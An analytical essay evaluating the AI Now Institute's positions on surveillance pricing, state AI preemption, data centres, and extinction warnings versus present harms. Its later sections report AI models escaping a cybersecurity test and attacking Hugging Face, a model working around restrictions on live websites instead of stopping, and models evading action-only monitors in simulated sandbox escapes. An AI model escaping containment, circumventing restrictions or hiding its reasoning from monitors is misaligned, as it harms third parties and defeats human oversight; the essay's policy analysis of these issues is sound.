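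A hypothetical example shows why economists disagree about the effect on customers. Suppose an item costs a shop $0.50, and Ann would pay up to $5 for it and Ben up to $3. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, its best choice is $3, which sells two items for a total profit of $5. If it can set individual prices, it charges Ann $5 and Ben $3, for a profit of $7. Ann pays $2 more and Ben still pays $3, so a ban on individual pricing would protect Ann.

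Now suppose Ben would pay only $2. The shop's best single price becomes $5, because one sale at $5 makes $4.50 and two sales at $2 make only $3, so Ben buys nothing. With individual prices, the shop would sell to Ben for $2 and Ann would still pay $5, so here the ban would hurt Ben and help nobody. A law can reduce this harm by exempting discounts that are open to everyone on published terms, such as student fares, but it would still prevent some cheap offers that are possible only with personal data.

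The case for a ban is stronger for wages. An app that offers nurses single shifts could identify those who are short of money and offer them less, and nurses who need the shift can't easily refuse. Katie Wells of AI Now studies these apps, and the institute published the second part of a report on them, *Uber for Nursing*, in April 2026.

It is not clear how common surveillance pricing is. The FTC began studying it in July 2024, with bipartisan support, and published early summaries in January 2025. Ferguson (2025), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the outgoing majority had rushed out hypothetical cases before staff had finished gathering facts. The staff agreed that they had much more to do before they could identify effects on prices. Under the zero-trust agenda, this uncertainty counts against the companies because they hold the data that would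 resolve it. That is a reasonable argument for making them disclose the data, but a weaker one for permanently banning the practice.

A 2025 Colorado bill would have banned the use of surveillance data to set prices and wages, but it did not become law. New York passed a milder law in May 2025 that requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. A retail trade group sued on free speech grounds, and a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025. Customers learn from the notice that the seller used their data, but not whether others paid less, so they can't judge whether they got a bad deal. New York's law is closer to the transparency that AI Now asked for in 2017 than to the ban it wants now, so it is weak evidence of the institute's influence.

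One practical advantage of a simple ban is that shops charging everyone the same price can comply for almost nothing, whereas audits, notices and records all cost money. Ferguson told senators in April 2026 that a rule on algorithmic pricing begun under President Biden would have had "staggering" compliance costs.

### Congress and the states

AI Now's staff have often taken these proposals to Congress. AI Now's *Policy Brief Archives* include Kak's October 2023 testimony on data minimisation, the principle that companies should collect only the data they need. West testified to the Senate that December on algorithms and competition, and Kak testified again in July 2024 on AI and privacy. These invitations are better evidence of AI Now's standing than of its influence on legislation, since Congress has not passed the broad privacy law that would put data minimisation into effect.

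By May 2025, House Republicans had added a clause to a budget bill to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It would have preempted state laws with no federal AI law to replace them. Kak testified against the clause at a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on 21 May. The House passed the bill by one vote the next day, with the clause still in it. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the clause.

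Many others opposed the clause alongside AI Now, including 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, the senator who led the effort to remove it, was one of the eight Republicans who had questioned Khan about her unpaid advisers. The vote to remove the clause passed by a margin of 98, so the clause would almost certainly have failed without the institute's opposition.

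The dispute continued after the vote. Later that July, AI Now helped lead a coalition that published a People's AI Action Plan, a day before the White House issued its own plan. Kak predicted that the official version would come "straight from Big Tech's mouth". The White House plan recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding funds. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a preemption law for Congress.

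The executive order threatened state AI laws but didn't repeal them, because only Congress or the courts can cancel a state law. West was still debating AI regulation in October 2026, when she appeared on the television network C-SPAN with Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The same month Mayor Mamdani accused the federal government of abdicating its responsibility for AI and urged New Yorkers to push back.

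The best argument for preemption is that differing state laws burden small companies. A start-up that sells hiring software across the country might face dozens of definitions of an automated decision, each with its own required notices and audits. Most of that work costs the same for a company with 100 customers as for one with 100,000. AI Now should take this argument seriously, because its own analysis of the market depends on the advantage that large companies get from spreading fixed costs. Ferguson has also warned that careless regulation would entrench Big Tech.

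The 2025 clause would have removed state protections without providing national ones. Congress could reduce the burden of compliance by setting a national minimum standard that states may exceed, by exempting small companies, or by choosing simple prohibitions, which cost small companies less than audits do. A single national standard would still be easier to follow, and AI Now's objection to it is strongest while Congress has no strict standard to offer.

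### The campaign against data centres

When the 2025 Landscape report came out, co-executive director Kak described a change in strategy. She said AI Now had concentrated on government policy, but policy would fail "unless power is built from below", and people needed to see AI as something that affected their own lives. Data centres suit this approach well because residents can see the building and may notice the power bill, and local officials often decide whether a company can build.

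AI Now's staff took the issue to local campaigners at a December 2025 event on using policy to stop data centre expansion. In April 2026 the institute published the *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit*, a guide to measures for state and local governments. The aim stated in its subtitle is to stop "rampant" expansion, which goes well beyond making companies pay their own costs.

On 19 October 2026 AI Now and More Perfect Union, a progressive media organisation, held the People's AI Assembly in New York. The speakers included the writers Arundhati Roy, Naomi Klein and Karen Hao, and the crowd cheered Khan. At the assembly Mamdani backed a major expansion of New York's existing moratorium on data centres, according to coverage listed by AI Now.

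This is the closest link between AI Now and a politician's position on data centres, since Mamdani spoke at the institute's event. His support is not yet law, and it doesn't show that AI Now changed his mind. The moratorium already existed, and he had other advisers with similar views, including Khan, who had helped to lead his transition team.

A town that imposes a moratorium on data centres gives up construction jobs and tax revenue, though far fewer people work in a finished centre than build it. Technology companies are among the largest buyers of renewable and nuclear power, and some of their investment in it would go elsewhere or never happen. If a company builds instead in a state with more coal and gas plants, emissions could rise.

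Campaigners can answer that a pause gives officials time to decide who should pay for new power lines, and that towns often give away much of the tax revenue through exemptions like Indiana's. AI Now also disputes the benefits of the nuclear investment. It argued in a November 2025 report, *Fission for Algorithms*, that the rush to power AI was undermining nuclear regulation. These replies are better arguments for a temporary pause with clear end conditions than for an open-ended ban.

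AI Now's own market analysis suggests another problem with a widespread moratorium. If hyperscalers profit from scarce computing, a moratorium would raise the value of the data centres they already own, and new competitors would find it hardest to build. The policy could slow the growth of AI but leave the same companies in charge, unless governments also imposed structural separation or limited what cloud companies can charge.

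The November 2026 midterm elections gave the campaign some encouragement. *Blood in the Machine*, the newsletter of AI Now's journalist in residence, Brian Merchant, announced that Americans had voted down "data centers, AI and oligarchy". Merchant discussed the results there with Sophie Song, the institute's data centre policy fellow, and two other writers. This is the campaigners' own interpretation. People choose candidates for many reasons, so a local vote on a particular data centre is much better evidence of what residents think of it than a change of party in Congress.

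Technology companies were also preparing for the new Congress. Within a week of the election, Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments, had hired a former Democratic senator. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had published an essay that the technology news site TechCrunch presented as an early attempt to shape the 2028 election.

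## Why does AI Now distrust extinction warnings and AI companies' safety claims, and is it right?

AI Now distrusts the industry's warnings almost as much as its promises. Leaders of frontier labs have long said that AI could end in catastrophe. "The AGI Mythology", a chapter of AI Now's 2025 Landscape report, argues that this talk makes their products look more powerful than they are. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, makes a separate argument based on safety engineering, which could be right even if the first is wrong.

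The first four steps below come from the AI Now Institute's chapter, and the fifth from its other work:

1. Nobody has defined AGI clearly or shown that it is near.
2. Talk of AGI attracts investment and excuses the costs of AI today.
3. Extinction warnings do the same, because they make flawed systems seem all-powerful.
4. The warnings draw attention and lawmaking away from present harms.
5. The industry shaped the public institutes that test AI for safety.

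### Is AGI near?

AI Now is right that the term "AGI" has no fixed meaning. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to count AI as AGI once it could make $100 billion in profits, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares powerful AI to geniuses in a data centre who could design weapons or cure diseases.

AI Now's evidence on the timing of AGI has become less convincing since it was published. The institute cited a March 2025 survey of nearly 500 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to AI Now, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, and 84% thought the neural networks behind large models were insufficient. Both questions were about whether existing methods would be enough, so a researcher could answer this way and still expect AGI soon from a new method.

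AI Now also cited scholars who argue that AI cannot create anything and can only remix what people have made. That is hard to maintain after the mathematics of 2026. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is well defined in four dimensions. In November a start-up's AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. Human experts have gone through that proof and understood it, according to Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

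The chapter's criticism of tests such as FrontierMath has held up better. AI Now called them poor proxies for real work because they contain only closed questions with clear answers. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and reported the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. AGI had therefore not arrived by late 2026, but a survey from early 2025 is no longer a good reason to think it is far off.

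### Who gains from the warnings?

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres by arguing that people would not solve climate change without AI. As a historical parallel, it points to the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the US government spent $1 billion in the 1980s amid fears of Japanese dominance, and which achieved little. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a commentary from the University of Pennsylvania, similarly describes data centre investment as partly "faith-based".

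This is a fair account of how talk of AGI helps to raise money, though Anthropic's sales show that customers now pay for what the models already do. It also doesn't show whether the predictions are true, since a drug company can profit from warnings about a disease that is real.

AI Now's claim about extinction warnings is weaker. It says the warnings advertise the systems they condemn and feed an arms race in which the US must keep dangerous tools from China. But elsewhere in *Artificial Power*, Brennan and colleagues recount how the industry fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on extreme risks that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

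AI Now can reply that companies like vague fear and dislike binding rules, and the companies' conduct fits that description. In that case, however, the warnings are useful to anyone who wants binding rules. Some of the people giving the warnings also have little commercial interest in them. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

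### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

Many others share AI Now's view that extinction warnings distract from AI's existing harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a journal article on risk assessment, discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. After new warnings in September 2026, Lennard (2026) made the same argument in The Intercept, in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*.

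Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, or how large the impact would be. The last experiment asked for all three.

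The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which participants thought more likely than extinction whatever they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some differences will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

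*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people fear extinction from AI, concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured opinions after people had read a few headlines, not after years of coverage, and none of the participants was there as a legislator. Although a voter can worry about two things at once, a committee that spends a month on extreme risks has a month less for wages or privacy. For now, the claim looks wrong about public opinion but is unproven for legislatures. Testing AI Now's claim about the law would require counting the hearings, staff time and bills on each subject over several years.

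### Khlaaf's case from safety engineering

Khlaaf's objection to companies' safety claims does not depend on anyone's motives. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) begin by asking how safe is safe enough, a question engineers must answer for any reactor or aircraft. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and a democratic society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life.

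Conventional safety assurance, as Khlaaf and West describe it, goes roughly like this:

1. Public institutions decide how much risk to tolerate in a particular use.
2. Engineers work out how the system could cause harm in that setting, for example by tracing a possible accident back to the faults that would lead to it.
3. They turn the tolerable risk into a target for each safety function.
4. They test whether the system meets its specification and does its job in real conditions.
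5. They present the argument and evidence in a safety case, which a regulator can use to approve or reject the system.

Engineers often express the targets as Safety Integrity Levels:

| Level | How often the safety function may fail when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Suppose that dangerous pressure builds up in a boiler once a year, and the regulator will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. The relief valve may then fail at most once in 5,000 uses, or 0.02% of the time, so it has to meet level 3.

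Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies skip the first step and confuse the others. Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to set a target, although a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target derived from an accepted level of risk. The companies also propose to show that a model will not try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe, but their frameworks do not define "catastrophe" or give an acceptable probability for it. Much of the evidence comes from tests of general ability and from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Aviation regulators, by contrast, certify a particular design for a particular use.

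Khlaaf and West also object to the emphasis on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, because a system that does what its operator intends can still kill people.

The lack of a number for the risk from AI is a serious gap. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large that risk was, according to *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026).

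Khlaaf wants to keep foundation models out of safety-critical and military systems until they pass conventional assurance. One of her main examples is Israel's use of these models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, despite evidence that they perform poorly in Arabic. The results can feed into other systems that recommend targets, so errors accumulate. If each of three steps were right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, all three would be right only 86% of the time. Another Israeli algorithm estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone.

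Military use of commercial models also creates a security problem. If the military and civilian versions are not properly separated, an adversary may be able to tamper with the shared training data or the model itself. AI Now continued this work in July 2026 with *Double Agents*, on how AI agents for cyber defence can magnify risks. That month, it and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, also published an analysis of AI targeting.

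Khlaaf's standard may be too strict in one respect. She and West reject average human performance as a benchmark because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. But if a model mistranslated 2% of messages and the available interpreters mistranslated 5%, a ban would increase the number of errors. They also write that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. The proofs of 2026 make that hard to accept as a general rule. Their narrower point about war is still plausible, because battlefields change quickly and enemies try to deceive the system.

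Starr's limit also makes AI Now's dismissal of extinction warnings harder to defend. A limit of 100 deaths a year per million people gives each person a 0.01% chance of death a year, or about 0.1% over a decade. According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Even if 10% is 50 times too high, the risk over the decade would still be 0.2%, twice Starr's limit.

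Khlaaf can answer that Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, not based on a measured failure rate. She has called claims of extinction unsubstantiated, according to AI Now Institute's *Press Archives*. But AI Now is asking for proof of danger here, while its zero-trust agenda requires companies to prove that their systems are safe. No company has shown that the risk of extinction is below 0.1%.

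### Poor security or loss of control?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had already gone to the police, without knowing whose models were responsible. The damage was limited, but observers regard it as the first real case of loss of control, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026).

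Anthropic reported incidents of its own in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

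AI Now blames the companies' security. Boyan Milanov, a senior research scientist there, told the New York Times that AI companies are responsible for failing to follow standard cybersecurity protocols. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, takes a similar view in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), which points out that good practice for preventing such breaches has long existed.

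Strong evidence supports this view. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that nobody was monitoring the models properly during tests, according to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

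Poor security explains how the models got out, but not why they attacked a company that was no part of the test, which is what worries alignment researchers. Better monitoring may also become harder to achieve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor with access only to their actions.

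This report also counts against AI Now's claim that the industry shaped the safety institutes, because an institute that served the industry would be unlikely to announce that the industry's products were becoming harder to oversee. Khlaaf and West criticise the British institute for evaluating general capabilities, much as the companies do, and the shared methods do suggest influence.

A model's escape from a test is far less serious than human extinction. People who fear extinction also predict that AI will improve faster than anyone learns to control it. The incidents of 2026 make that prediction more credible, because they involved models whose developers were already trying to restrict them. The incidents also support AI Now's belief that commercial pressure makes companies careless. The two explanations are compatible, since a rushed company is more likely to lose control of a model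 that is hard to control.

### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Days later Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

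AI Now's staff responded that autumn by turning the discussion back to present harms and the companies' conduct. In October, at a New York Times roundtable on rules for AI companies, Kate Brennan argued against focusing on abstract risk, according to AI Now. In November, Khlaaf told WIRED that the field of risk assessment already had rigorous methods for dealing with real safety concerns.

Some writers on the left now think that critics of the industry should take the warnings more seriously. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in The Nation, Futrelle (2026) urges both fear and aggressive regulation. AI Now could adopt that position without giving up its analysis of corporate power, since the risk that a company might lose control of its models strengthens the case for regulating it.

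Amodei's proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) overlap with AI Now's programme. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). AI Now has reason to share that suspicion, since large companies can more easily afford the compliance costs. But the plan is more than marketing, because it would also restrict Anthropic.

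### Independent testing

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing factions rather than two sides. Several of them support independent testing, and AI Now has called for it since long before the frontier labs agreed to allow it.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can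 redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements let outsiders see models before release, which matters because both the Hugging Face attack and many of Anthropic's incidents happened during testing. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, likewise argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. Conventional product certification could miss these uses because the model is not on sale.

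These outside evaluations still fall short of what AI Now wants. The companies chose the evaluators and agreed to the terms, and without a law they could later choose others or end the access. Amodei's plan for compulsory outside testing would address part of this problem but leave Khlaaf's main question open. Testers can report how often a model misbehaves, but a public body still has to decide what rate is acceptable.
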